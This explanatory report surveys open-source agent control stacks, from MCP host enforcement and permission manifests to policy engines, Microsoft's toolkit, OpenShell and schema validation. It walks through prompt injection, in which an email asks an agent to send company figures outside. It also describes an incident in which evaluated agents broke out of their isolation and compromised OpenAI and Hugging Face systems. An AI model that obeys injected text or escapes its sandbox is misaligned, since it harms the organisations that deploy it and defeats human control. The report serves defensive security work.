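# Open-source tools for declaring and enforcing AI agent permissions, and how they are tested

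## What is an agent control stack?

An agent control stack is software that lets someone write down what an AI agent may do and blocks actions outside those limits. It runs outside the AI model, so a company can replace the model and keep the limits. If the stack works, it enforces the limits even when the model behaves badly.

### Agents, hosts and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the host, runs it in a loop. The host sends the model some text, carries out any action the reply proposes, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The proposed action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.

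Take an assistant that reads an employee's inbox and answers routine messages. Its employer wants it to write only to addresses inside the company. (Microsoft used nearly the same case in June 2026 to introduce its Agent Control Specification, a format for declaring limits of this kind.) When the model proposes to send a message, the host receives something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
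  "arguments": {
    "to": "priya@ourcompany.example",
    "subject": "Thursday's meeting",
    "body": "We have moved to room 4B."
  }
}
```

A proposed action is only text until the host acts on it. A control stack operates mostly between the proposal and the action.

Many agents find and call tools on separate servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes the exchange. The host's client software asks a server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model. If the schema only requires "to" to be a string, it doesn't restrict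 who the recipient is, so a competitor's address is as valid as Priya's.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and handling consent, which includes checking whether an agent may send a particular message. The specification also requires servers to implement access controls, but it withholds the full conversation from them, so a mail server can check that an account may send mail without knowing what the agent read a minute earlier. It only recommends ("SHOULD") that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Microsoft has noted that most MCP development kits leave confirmation prompts and result checks to the host application. In April 2026, Microsoft described the protocol as having no built-in point at which a policy is evaluated before a call runs, so whoever builds the host has to add one.

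### Why a rule in the prompt does not enforce anything

The easiest way to limit the email agent is to add a line such as "Send email only to addresses inside the company" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host sends with every request. This often works, but the problem is that the line becomes part of the model's input.

Suppose an outsider emails the employee and includes a request to send the quarterly figures to an outside address. The agent has to read the message, since reading mail is its job. The company's rule and the outsider's request are now in one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why it is harder to fix than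 SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, because the database engine then never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

Developers can still make the attack harder by putting markers around untrusted text or training models to give more weight to instructions from a trusted source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that the training reduces the risk without removing it, and adds that researchers have evaluated it mostly on static models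 rather than on deployed agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, takes the firmest position. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The record it cites, which goes back to attacks on image classifiers, gives little reason to doubt this.

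Two measurements give a rough idea of how well written rules work. In the same April 2026 post, Microsoft reported an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, with instructions in the prompt as the only safeguard. The violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft read as more than one in four adversarial cases. If that reading is right, 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts led to violations. The sample is small, and Microsoft published the figure while introducing a toolkit meant to do better.

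*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested cases in which the model could not see a fact that determined whether an action broke the rules. Putting the policy in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, or 122 of 300 cases. This was a big improvement, but it did not reliably prevent violations. The benchmark measures the effect of missing information as well as disobedience. For example, a model may accept that it must write only to current employees but have no way to know that one of them left on Friday. Moving the rule from the prompt to a separate checker will not help in such a case unless the checker has the missing fact.

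The problem can also arise without an attacker. The email agent might misread a thread and copy in a supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, whether a bad action comes from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective. David C similarly advises putting the effort into deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and assuming that some malicious text will reach the model. A prompt rule is still worth having, since an agent that knows the rule will propose fewer forbidden messages, but blocking those messages can't depend on it.

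### The parts of a stack, and one message through them

The company's limit begins as a manifest, a machine-readable file that declares permissions or specifies where and how to check them. For the email agent, the manifest might name the send_email tool, require a check before every call to it, and point to a rule that compares the recipient's domain with the company's own.

Before the agent starts, a validator checks that the manifest has the required fields, with the right types and permitted values. This check is called schema validation. If the author has left out the tool's name, the validator reports the mistake before the agent sends any mail.

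Once the agent is running, the policy engine takes a proposed action and its context and returns a verdict, such as allow, deny or ask a human. The enforcement point is where that verdict takes effect. It is often the host, which either runs the tool call or doesn't. It can also be the operating system when the agent runs in a sandbox, as with NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell. A sandbox is an environment that limits a process's files, network and privileges. Finally, the log records what the agent attempted and the engine's verdict.

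Now suppose the employee asks the agent to send a meeting summary to everyone on a thread that includes Priya and an outside consultant. The model proposes two calls to send_email. The host holds the first call and passes the tool's name, the arguments and the relevant context to the policy engine. Priya's domain matches, so the engine returns allow and the host sends the message. The consultant's domain does not match, so the engine returns deny. The host never contacts the mail server for that call, and the model receives a refusal instead of a result. It can then tell the employee that one copy was not sent. Both calls are recorded in the log.

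None of this depends on the model understanding the rule, but it does depend on the host obeying the verdict. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, as documented in June 2026, the engine only returns decisions and the host must enforce them, so a host that ignored a deny would send the message anyway. The specification is part of Microsoft's larger Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* (May 2026) states that the audit trail covers attempts and decisions but does not verify what happened in the outside world. An entry for the message to Priya therefore shows that the host had permission to send it, but not whether it reached her.

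### Least privilege, deny by default, fail closed

Three old design rules recur in almost every project of this kind, and the email agent needs all of them.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The assistant has to read one inbox and write to colleagues. It doesn't need to delete mail or run shell commands, so it should not have tools for either. This limits the damage if other defenses fail, because even an agent completely fooled by an attacker can only read that inbox and write to colleagues. It could still leak information within those limits, for example by sending one colleague's salary review to another.

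Under deny by default, the stack refuses anything that no rule allows. MCP lets a server's list of tools change over time, so the mail server's operator could add a forward_email tool. If the company's only rule prohibits external use of send_email, calls to the new tool go through unchecked. With deny by default, the stack refuses them until someone writes a rule that allows them.

A control stack fails closed if it refuses an action when the check itself breaks, for example because the policy engine crashes or cannot read the recipient field. No assistant can then send mail until an administrator repairs the engine. Some companies will find this hard to accept on a busy morning and be tempted to let messages through until the repair is done. Those messages would go out unchecked, and nobody could see which ones the engine would have blocked.

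Failing closed is different from denying by default. According to its May 2026 limitations page, Microsoft's toolkit did the first but not the second. It denied an action when an error occurred during policy evaluation. When no policies were loaded, it allowed every action, because an empty rule set was not an error and the default was allow. Microsoft recommended a strict mode that denied by default for production use.

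### Well formed, as intended, enforced

A company that has written a manifest for its email agent can ask whether the file is well formed, whether it expresses what the author meant, and whether anything enforces it. The answers are independent, and much of the confusion about these tools comes from mixing up the questions.

Checking that the manifest is well formed is easiest, because the validator does it automatically. A pass means only that software can read the manifest, so one that permits email to any address on the internet can still pass.

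It is much harder to check whether the manifest matches its author's intention, because that intention was first expressed in ordinary language. "Inside the company" doesn't specify whether to include a contractor with a company address or a subsidiary that uses another domain. A rule that compares domains will always admit the contractor and refuse the subsidiary, without raising an error. The manifest may also omit things its author never thought to write down. For example, the salary review in the earlier example breaks no rule about recipients. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users and the system require, and that how to verify this remains an open research problem.

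Enforcement can fail even when the policy files are correct. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" while no rule applies to it. Enforcement can also be partial. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every request pass through the check. A check on `send_email` doesn't cover other tools that can move information out of the company.

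### Where the ideas come from

Very little of this began with AI. Operating systems have long had to run programs that their designers did not trust. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined the access control list, a list of who may use a given object. Its glossary also defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The email problem is roughly the same, with an agent in place of the program. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged the influence of operating systems when it called the layered design of its toolkit "OS-inspired".

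On Android, an app's developer picks from a fixed set of permissions and the user approves them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this approach works poorly for agents. An app is built for a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can decide in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent receives its task in natural language, and that task may change partway through the conversation.

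The third source is policy-as-code, which means writing authorization rules in a formal language that an engine evaluates the same way each time. The established engines are Open Policy Agent, which uses the language Rego, and Cedar. In its June 2026 announcement, Microsoft judged that they were mature but had no built-in representation of an agent's loop, because they can evaluate a request but don't determine when a host should consult them or what context it should supply. Much of the newer software handles those two tasks.

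The need for an agent control stack grew as developers connected models to real systems. An agent deceived by a malicious email can take harmful actions, such as sending out a company's quarterly figures, whereas a chatbot can only write bad text. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes permission gates and constrained tool schemas as a move from fragile text prompts to enforceable interfaces, and says that deployments also need allowlists, sandboxes and audit logs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced model-level safeguards, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the control stack itself, so the policy engine and the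 sandbox have to withstand hostile input from the agent they limit.

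## Which open-source projects exist, and how mature are they?

Most of the software that connects a policy engine to an agent's loop appeared in 2026. A few companies publish large projects that thousands of developers noticed within weeks, and individuals publish small ones that very few people install. Both usually label their work a preview, an alpha or a version below 1.0.

### The projects

The broadest project is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's launch post of 2 April 2026, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists seven packages. One is a policy engine, and the others cover areas such as agent identity, reliability and compliance reports. A company can install any one of them separately. The newest version in Microsoft's *Releases* is 4.1.0, from 9 June. Microsoft introduced the toolkit's Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June.

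NVIDIA's OpenShell enforces permissions at the operating-system level, outside the agent. It runs an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, in a container and blocks forbidden file access, network connections and system calls. *NVIDIA Launches OpenShell Runtime for Safer Autonomous AI Agents* (Ellis, 2026) dates the release to 16 March, about three weeks after NVIDIA created the repository. NVIDIA (2026) announced version 0.0.41 on 14 May.

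Galileo (2026), which sells monitoring for agents, released Agent Control on 11 March. It keeps policies in one place, so a security team can change them without taking agents offline. It is separate from Microsoft's ACS, despite the similar name.

Other products sit between the agent and the services it calls. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 7 October 2026) describes one from the security company Tuskira that checks each MCP call against a profile of permitted tools. The older tool hoop interprets the traffic of databases, Kubernetes clusters and remote shells, so it can stop a command that would delete a table. wal.sh's *Agent Permission Guardrails*, a set of personal research notes, found no other widely adopted open-source tool that does this for PostgreSQL.

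Some hosts have permission rules built in. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, two open-source coding agents that run in a terminal, let the user decide what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox as a separate runtime in which developers can run other programs.

The remaining projects come from individuals or very small teams. *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (Wanger, 2026) specifies an architecture in which the model fills in typed fields and never writes a raw command. *AgentPermit* (rogerchappel, 2026) is a simulator that compares a list of proposed actions with a policy. The other two projects are listed on package trackers. Socket lists *toolgovern-cli*, which checks calls before they run, and depscope lists *aigp* (2026), a self-described open standard for proving which policies an agent used.

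The table describes the projects as of early October 2026. "Latest" means the newest version found in the publishers' pages, package indexes and news reports used for the table, and several projects have probably released newer versions since. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Project | Publisher | Licence | First release | Latest | What a user declares | Where enforced | Stated maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
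| Agent Governance Toolkit | Microsoft | MIT | March 2026 | 4.1.0, 9 June 2026 | Rules for agent actions | Host, through framework extensions | Public preview |
| Agent Control Specification | Microsoft | MIT | 2 June 2026 | 0.3.1-beta, June 2026 | When to check, and against which policy | Host | Public preview |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 March 2026 | 0.0.41, 14 May 2026 | Files, network, processes, model access | Container, kernel, network proxy | Alpha (March 2026) |
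| Agent Control | Galileo | Apache 2.0 | 11 March 2026 | — | Central controls on agent behaviour | Agent, through a central server | — |
| AI Agent Gateway | Tuskira | — | By 7 October 2026 | — | Tools each profile may use | MCP gateway | — |
| hoop | hoop.dev | — | — | 1.230.2, 8 October 2026 | Operations to block, mask or send for approval | Protocol gateway | — |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | April 2025 | — | File and network access, when to ask | Host and operating system | — |
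| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache 2.0 | June 2025 | — | Permitted tools, when to ask | Host, optional sandbox | — |
| Sandbox Runtime | Anthropic | Apache 2.0 | October 2025 | — | File paths and network domains | Operating system, network proxy | Research preview (October 2025) |
| Open Agent Trust Stack | Wanger, ThirdKey AI | CC BY 4.0 | — | 1.1.0, April 2026 | Tool contracts and policies | Any runtime that implements it | Release, evaluation ongoing |
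| AgentPermit | rogerchappel | MIT | May 2026 | Updated 26 May 2026 | Allow, warn and deny rules | Nowhere (simulation only) | — |
| toolgovern-cli | Two maintainers | Apache 2.0 | — | 0.1.5 | Shell, file, network and credential access | Middleware before the call | — |
| AIGP | open-aigp | Apache 2.0 | By February 2026 | 1.0.0, by February 2026 | Approved policies, prompts and tools | Nowhere (evidence only) | — |

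Some of these projects can be used together. A company could use OpenShell to limit what an agent's process can reach and ACS to decide whether a particular email may go out. Version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's toolkit also added support for intercepting shell commands in OpenShell. AgentPermit and AIGP can't block anything, though a simulator is still useful for finding mistakes in a policy.

Licences are unlikely to prevent adoption, since MIT and Apache 2.0 both allow commercial use in closed products. The Open Agent Trust Stack is a document under a Creative Commons licence, so adopting it means building or finding software that follows it. Wanger describes one such runtime, Symbiont, which he says has run autonomously for about eight months.

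Most of the projects in the table come from web searches, GitHub catalogues and sites that track Python packages. This skews the selection toward projects whose publishers issue press releases or put "agent" in the name. The table omits tools that companies keep private and permission checks inside larger products. It also includes only a sample of the small projects. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, has many more, and nobody seems to keep a reliable count.

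### Who uses and maintains them

Microsoft's toolkit has the most visible following. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated assessment on the consultancy site Rubinlake that was online by September 2026, counted about 6,180 GitHub stars and 1,105 forks. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention more than use. The package tracker depscope, on its page *agent-governance-toolkit*, recorded 12,488 downloads a week when version 3.3.0, from late April, was current. Automated builds may download the same package many times a day, so the number of organisations using it could be far smaller. Rubinlake found no cited production deployment.

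The toolkit also depends heavily on one person. Rubinlake found that one maintainer had done most of the work and that 265 issues were open. *microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit*, an undated tracker page, lists 155 contributors, but some may have fixed only a typo. Microsoft could assign other engineers if that maintainer left. A lone developer's project has no other engineers to assign, although anyone may copy the code and continue it.

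NVIDIA's *OpenShell* (2026) attracted attention even faster. A copy from 25 March shows 3,768 stars, 29 days after NVIDIA created the repository. At least one project, NVIDIA's own NemoClaw, depends on OpenShell to create sandboxes. This gives NVIDIA a practical reason to maintain OpenShell but doesn't show that outsiders rely on it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe NemoClaw as an early preview too.

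The smallest projects show little sign of use. AgentPermit had no stars when a catalogue indexed it in May 2026, though its repository was only 13 days old. Socket lists 214 weekly downloads for toolgovern-cli, while depscope recorded five for AIGP and four for agent-gov, a compliance engine. AIGP and agent-gov each had one maintainer, and AIGP had published one version.

Depscope nevertheless marks agent-gov "safe to use", giving it full marks for security and none for popularity. The package has no known vulnerabilities, but that means little when almost nobody has looked for any. The label is also no evidence that agent-gov would stop a forbidden action.

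Frequent releases are not a reliable sign of maturity either, because they may mean that the maintainers are fixing problems quickly or that they have not settled the design. The package axor-core, a self-described governance kernel, went from 0.1.0 on 14 April 2026 to 0.7.1 on 26 May, and piwheels' *axor-core* (2026) lists ten releases in those six weeks. Microsoft published ten releases of its toolkit in the seven weeks to 9 June.

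Many of these packages have similar names, so it is easy to install the wrong one. PyPI lists agent-gov, ai-agent-governance and agent-governance-toolkit, as well as *AgentGuard*, another governance layer. One small project had to publish as py-agent-kernel because Microsoft already held the name agent-os-kernel, according to agent-kernel's *Changelog* (2026). PyPI's *recent updates for ai-agent-governance* (2026) lists a package from 1 March under the personal email address of Imran Siddique, who created Microsoft's toolkit. The package's description closely matches the toolkit's, so it looks like a forerunner. It is safer to copy a package's name from the publisher's repository.

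### What "public preview" means in practice

Microsoft previously offered the toolkit as an unofficial release. PyPI's *Agent Governance* preserves an earlier notice that called the package a "community preview" for testing and evaluation only, without an official Microsoft signature. PyPI's *recent updates for agent_governance_toolkit* (2026) shows that this changed within a day, with version 2.3.0 released as a "Community Edition" early on 26 March and version 3.0.0 as a "Public Preview" late the same day.

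Microsoft's *Agent Governance* defines the current label to mean that Microsoft has signed the package and that its interfaces may change before general availability, when a vendor normally commits to a stable product. Release notes from May describe the packages as "production-quality". A signature can show that a package came from Microsoft and wasn't altered on the way, but it can't show that the rules inside work. Because the interfaces may change, a host written for one version may stop working with the next.

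Users have already run into this problem. On 22 April, Microsoft released version 3.2.0 with encrypted messaging between agents, but the JavaScript package lacked the encryption module. A fix the same day added it, and a second fix a few hours later repaired import paths that failed when the software ran. On 1 June, version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. The old names still work, but they now trigger deprecation notices, according to PyPI's *agent_governance_toolkit_core*. Users can expect more work with version 5.0, in which Microsoft plans to make ACS the policy layer.

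Users are usually advised to pin a version, which means installing exactly that version until they choose to upgrade. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but delays security fixes, and the toolkit has needed many. Version 3.6.0, released in May, contained 319 fixes from what Microsoft called a security hardening sprint. Version 4.0.0, which reorganised the packages, fixed ways to bypass authorization in the core of the policy engine. A company that stayed on 3.7.0 to avoid the reorganisation kept those weaknesses, unless Microsoft also fixed the older version.

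When Microsoft launched the toolkit in April, it advertised "execution rings", levels of privilege that limit what an agent can do. In the May notes for 3.6.0, it wrote that the rings had previously been "stubs", or placeholder code, and now enforced real boundaries. People who chose the toolkit for this feature in April therefore had less isolation than the launch post suggested.

A user therefore has to read the release notes before each upgrade. The project's GitHub page is the place to read them, because Microsoft's *Changelog* on the documentation site was still an empty placeholder in June. Rubinlake recommends a time-limited trial on one non-critical agent and advises waiting for stable packages before committing to production use. That seems right given the first three months of releases.

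NVIDIA called OpenShell "alpha software" in March and described it as serving one developer, in one environment, through one gateway. Support for many users in an enterprise was still a goal. Wanger's "release" label on version 1.1.0 of the Open Agent Trust Stack applies to the finished text, and Wanger asks readers to treat the stack as a proposed architecture, not a fully validated system.

### Rival formats

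A company that writes rules for one of these tools can't move them to another without changing them. ACS and OpenShell both use YAML files, but with different contents, while AgentPermit uses JSON. ACS and OpenShell can also both evaluate rules written in Rego, but ACS applies them to a record of a tool call and OpenShell applies them to a network connection. A rule that checks the email recipient in an ACS tool call would find no recipient in OpenShell.

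Microsoft presents ACS as the common format, an open specification independent of any one framework or policy engine, so that an agent can keep the same manifest when it moves from one host to another. The project's site carries endorsements from eleven companies, including IBM, KPMG and Zscaler. Most are general statements of support, though KPMG and Aviatrix say they took part in a private preview. Geordie, a security vendor, provides better evidence of uptake because its policy editor can import and export files aligned with the ACS formats.

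It is too early to call ACS a standard. CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, endorses ACS, but Galileo had already named CrewAI among the first to integrate the rival Agent Control. Microsoft has not settled on a single format either. In May it contributed a schema for limits and approvals on tool calls to Agent Spec, a separate standard that Oracle hosts, and promised to adopt the result. The copy of ACS inside Microsoft's toolkit also differs from the original in some verdicts and fields.

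Shared control of the project might make rivals more willing to adopt it. When it launched the toolkit, Microsoft said it hoped to move the project to a foundation and was talking to OWASP, a non-profit for software security, as well as the LF AI & Data Foundation and the Coalition for Secure AI. In May it added a charter, a governance document and a list of maintainers to the repository. Rubinlake found that the project had not yet moved. Until it does, Microsoft alone can decide how the format changes. Two older policy engines, Open Policy Agent and OpenFGA, already belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to wal.sh.

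### Standards work

The closest thing to an industry-wide format is Agent Plugins 1.0, a packaging format that people from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published on 6 August 2026. Google has since joined them. A plugin can contain skills, which are written instructions for an agent, and connections to MCP servers. According to Apache Magpie, a project that distributes 70 such skills, the standard covers only those two things and rejects fields it does not define. It is therefore not a permission manifest. It also leaves out hooks, the scripts that a host runs at set points in its loop, so a plugin can't use the standard format to include a check on tool calls.

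Apache Magpie packages the same skills with five different manifests because, in August 2026, no single file worked with every coding agent. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI each had their own manifest. Agreement on how to declare permissions will probably take longer, because describing what an agent may do is much harder than describing a folder of instructions.

Public bodies and non-profits have mostly worked on risks and identity. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for agentic applications, such as tool misuse and rogue agents. Developers can use it as a checklist, but it doesn't define a file that a policy engine could read. Microsoft claims that its toolkit addresses all ten risks, based on its own mapping. In April, that mapping relied on the execution rings for two of the risks, but Microsoft didn't replace the rings' placeholder code until a month later.

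In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public for information about securing AI agents. Microsoft's documentation includes a response to that request and a mapping to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, but neither gives developers a common permission format.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops OAuth, a framework that lets a program act on a user's behalf without the user's password. MCP uses a version of OAuth, and wal.sh classes OAuth as a control on the agent's identity. OAuth can establish that the email assistant may send mail from an employee's account, but the company still needs its own rule to stop a message to the outside consultant.

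## What can a permission manifest declare, and what does a validator check?

The rival formats differ partly because different people write them. A company that runs an agent writes a manifest to limit what the agent can do. A tool's author writes one to state what the tool needs, much as a phone app requests camera access. A website's owner writes one to tell visiting agents what they may do there. These authors know different things and control different software, so they declare different permissions, and only some of them can enforce what they declare.

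### Limits set by whoever runs the agent

*agent-perms*, which the GitHub user Mearman publishes, is a format for limiting coding agents. (A tool by rgharris, also named *agent-perms*, is a separate project.) In version 5.9.5, a team keeps its rules in the project's main folder, in a file called `.agents/permissions.json`:

```json
{
  "defaultMode": "standard",
  "rules": [
    { "tool": "Read", "tier": "allow" },
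    { "tool": "Read", "pattern": "./payroll.csv", "tier": "deny" },
    { "tool": "Bash", "pattern": "git:*", "tier": "allow" },
    { "tool": "Bash", "pattern": "git push:*", "tier": "ask" }
  ]
}
```

Each rule names a tool, such as `Read`, which opens files, or `Bash`, which runs shell commands. It also gives a verdict, which the format calls a tier. A rule can add a pattern that the tool's input must match, or a condition on the current folder or code branch. Other optional fields cover sub-agents, sandboxing, network domains and environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the system that starts it).

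The evaluator checks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, regardless of their order in the file. A `git push` matches the last two rules above, so the agent has to ask the user. If no rule matches, the default mode applies, and in "standard" mode the agent also has to ask.

Permission rules often come from more than one file. A developer can keep personal rules in a second file that isn't committed to the team's shared repository, and the loader also searches parent folders. A deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other, while allow rules from all the files are combined. A developer's personal file therefore can't remove a ban or a confirmation that the team requires, but it can allow anything the team's rules don't mention.

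For the default mode, however, the loader keeps the value from the last file it reads, while the sync command, which copies the rules into each agent's own settings, keeps the most restrictive value. If the team chooses "readonly" and a developer's personal file has "autonomous", the loader uses "autonomous" and the sync command uses "readonly".

agentguard, a Python library, merges more cautiously when one agent hands work to another. It keeps only the tools that both manifests permit and forbids every tool that either one forbids, so the combined manifest is never wider than its sources.

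Converting a permission file to another format can also lose rules. *agent-perms* converts its file into the native settings of several coding agents, and according to its documentation, the conversion for Claude Code is lossless. Crush, another coding agent, supports only a list of allowed tools, without bans or patterns. Converting the file above for Crush would keep the permission to read files but lose the ban on `payroll.csv`.

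Microsoft's Agent Control Specification manifest and OpenShell's policy file also belong to this group. Operators don't always need a structured format, though. Google's Fuchsia operating system project keeps its rules for coding agents in plain text files with names such as `read_only.txt` and `never_allow.txt`.

### Needs stated by a tool's author

The author of an extension doesn't know which company will install it or what that company's rules are. The Agent Extension Manifest (AEM) therefore describes the extension's needs and leaves the decision to the customer. It belongs to agentsec, a command-line tool for packaging, signing and installing extensions. According to agentsec's *AEM Manifest Schema*, version 0 of the format has fields for the extension's identity, type and version, followed by its permissions. A mail-sorting extension might declare these:

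```json
"permissions": {
  "files": { "read": ["sorting-rules/*.json"], "write": [] },
  "network": {
    "domains": ["mail.ourcompany.example"],
    "allow_ip_literals": false
  },
  "process": { "allow_shell": false, "allow_subprocess": false }
}
```

The extension reads its own rule files and contacts one mail server by name. It doesn't need to contact raw IP addresses, run shell commands or start other programs. A new manifest starts with every list empty and every switch off, and agentsec's *Declaring Permissions* advises authors to add only what the extension needs.

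A conflict can arise only between the author's manifest and the customer's policy, so there is nothing to merge. The customer lists denied permissions in a file, and agentsec's *Policy File Schema* describes how the installer compares that file with the manifest. In "enforce" mode, any match stops the installation, while in "warn" mode the installer prints the match and continues.

AgentBound, a research system for MCP servers, uses a coarser manifest (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025). It contains a short description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files. The server's author can't know which folder a user will want the server to read, so the user specifies the folder when the server starts. If the agent then requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, such as access to environment variables, AgentBound aborts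 the run.

### Terms set by a website

Website owners can use *agent-permissions.json* to publish terms for agents they don't run or install, as they do with robots.txt for search engines. The format comes from the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group, which still labels it a work in progress. An agent looks for the file at a standard address on the site. A single page can link to a different file, which overrides the site's default for that page (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*).

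The main field, `resource_rules`, covers actions on parts of a page. Each rule has a verb such as `click_element` or `submit_form`, a CSS selector for the elements it applies to, and a true-or-false value for whether the agent may take that action. Optional modifiers can limit how often the agent acts, restrict the hours when it may act, or require a person's confirmation. The `strict` field determines whether actions that no rule covers are forbidden or allowed. The `api` field points agents to interfaces they can use instead of clicking through pages.

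When rules conflict in this format, a rule for a specific verb overrides a rule for all verbs, and the usual CSS priorities decide between rules for the same verb. A permission can therefore override a ban. Marro and colleagues give one example rule that forbids clicking anything with the class `no-agent` and another that permits clicking the element with the id `post` up to ten times an hour. If a site's "Post" button had both the class and the id, the agent could click it, because CSS ranks an id above a class. A manifest author used to deny-first formats could easily get this wrong.

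Another field, `action_guidelines`, holds rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. No browser can enforce such a rule mechanically, so the agent's software passes it to the model in the prompt, where it has the same weaknesses as any other prompt rule. The field also gives a hostile site a place to put instructions for the model. Marro and colleagues recommend treating the manifest's text as untrusted, like any other text on the page.

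A rival proposal, A2WF, defines a file called `siteai.json`, in which site owners can also set legal terms and require agents to identify themselves.

### Checking the form

Most of these projects check their files with JSON Schema, a language for describing what a JSON file may contain. A schema is itself a JSON file. This is a shortened version of the one for a website's resource rule:

```json
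{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["verb", "selector", "allowed"],
  "properties": {
    "verb": { "enum": ["read_content", "click_element"] },
    "selector": { "type": "string" },
    "allowed": { "type": "boolean" },
    "modifiers": { "type": "object" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator compares a manifest with the schema and reports every mismatch. A rule without a selector fails because `required` lists that field. The verb `press_button` fails because it is not among the values under `enum`. The entry `"allowed": "no"` fails because "no" is text and the schema requires true or false.

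The last line of the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, which makes the validator reject unknown fields. Without that line, a file that misspelled `modifiers` as `modifier` would pass, and the agent's software would probably never read a requirement for human confirmation placed inside that field.

Schemas vary a lot in how much they require. AEM rejects unknown fields at every level, and its validator also checks that the version number has the standard form. In *agent-perms* every field is optional, so a manifest with no rules, even just `{}`, passes validation.

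Even a strict schema checks character patterns more than meaning. The website format requires a time window to look like "08:00-20:00 UTC", but its pattern also accepts the impossible window "25:00-29:00 UTC".

The schema and the written specification also differ on which fields are mandatory. Marro and colleagues' paper lists `metadata` and `resource_rules`, while the schema in the project's repository requires `metadata` and `strict`. A manifest that follows the paper and omits `strict` is therefore invalid under the schema.

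Under the same specification, agents should treat an unfamiliar verb as forbidden, so that later versions can add verbs. But the current schema accepts only the verbs it lists, so one new verb makes the whole file fail validation. Agents should then treat the file as absent and use their own defaults. As the documents stand, if a site adopts a new verb early, agents that still use the old schema could disregard all its other bans.

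### Checking for contradictions

A file can have the right form and still contradict itself. An AEM manifest could allow shell commands but forbid starting other programs, although running a shell normally means starting another program. None of agentsec's documented checks compares the two settings. In agentguard, an author can list permitted web addresses but leave the general switch for external access off, and the library then refuses every listed address. An *agent-perms* file can allow `git status` below a rule that denies all shell commands, but the allow rule then has no effect.

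These examples err on the side of refusal, but they suggest that the manifest's author meant something else. Software can find many such cases by comparing fields, though each format needs its own comparisons. The *Agent Permissions Python Library*, a companion to the website format, runs what it calls semantic checks in addition to schema validation, but its introductory documentation does not list the checks.

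These checks cannot establish whether a permission is sensible. agentsec's *Security Guarantees* explains that strict parsing catches typos but doesn't determine whether a list of domains is reasonable, and its *Publishing Checklist* lists a valid manifest and minimal permissions as separate items. Firefox's AI policy files are part of the browser's source code, where developers review every change, and Firefox's documentation calls automatic validation a development aid and not a security boundary.

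### Checking against the tools that exist

The most serious gap is between the manifest and the installed software. Suppose the company with the email agent sets up a second assistant, which only sorts mail and must never send any. The administrator writes:

```json
{
  "defaultMode": "standard",
  "rules": [
    { "tool": "send_email", "tier": "deny" }
  ]
}
```

The new mail server's sending tool is called `mail.send`. The file passes its schema because the schema requires a tool's name to be text but does not list which names exist. When the model proposes a call to `mail.send`, the evaluator looks for a rule with that name and finds none, so the ban never applies and the evaluator uses the default mode. The verdict is "ask" instead of the "deny" the administrator wanted, and an employee who clicks "yes" out of habit sends the message. If the default allowed unlisted tools, the message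 would go out without a prompt.

Testing can hide this mistake. The `check` command in *agent-perms* takes a tool's name and returns the verdict. An administrator who copies `send_email` from the manifest into the test gets "deny" and concludes that the rule works.

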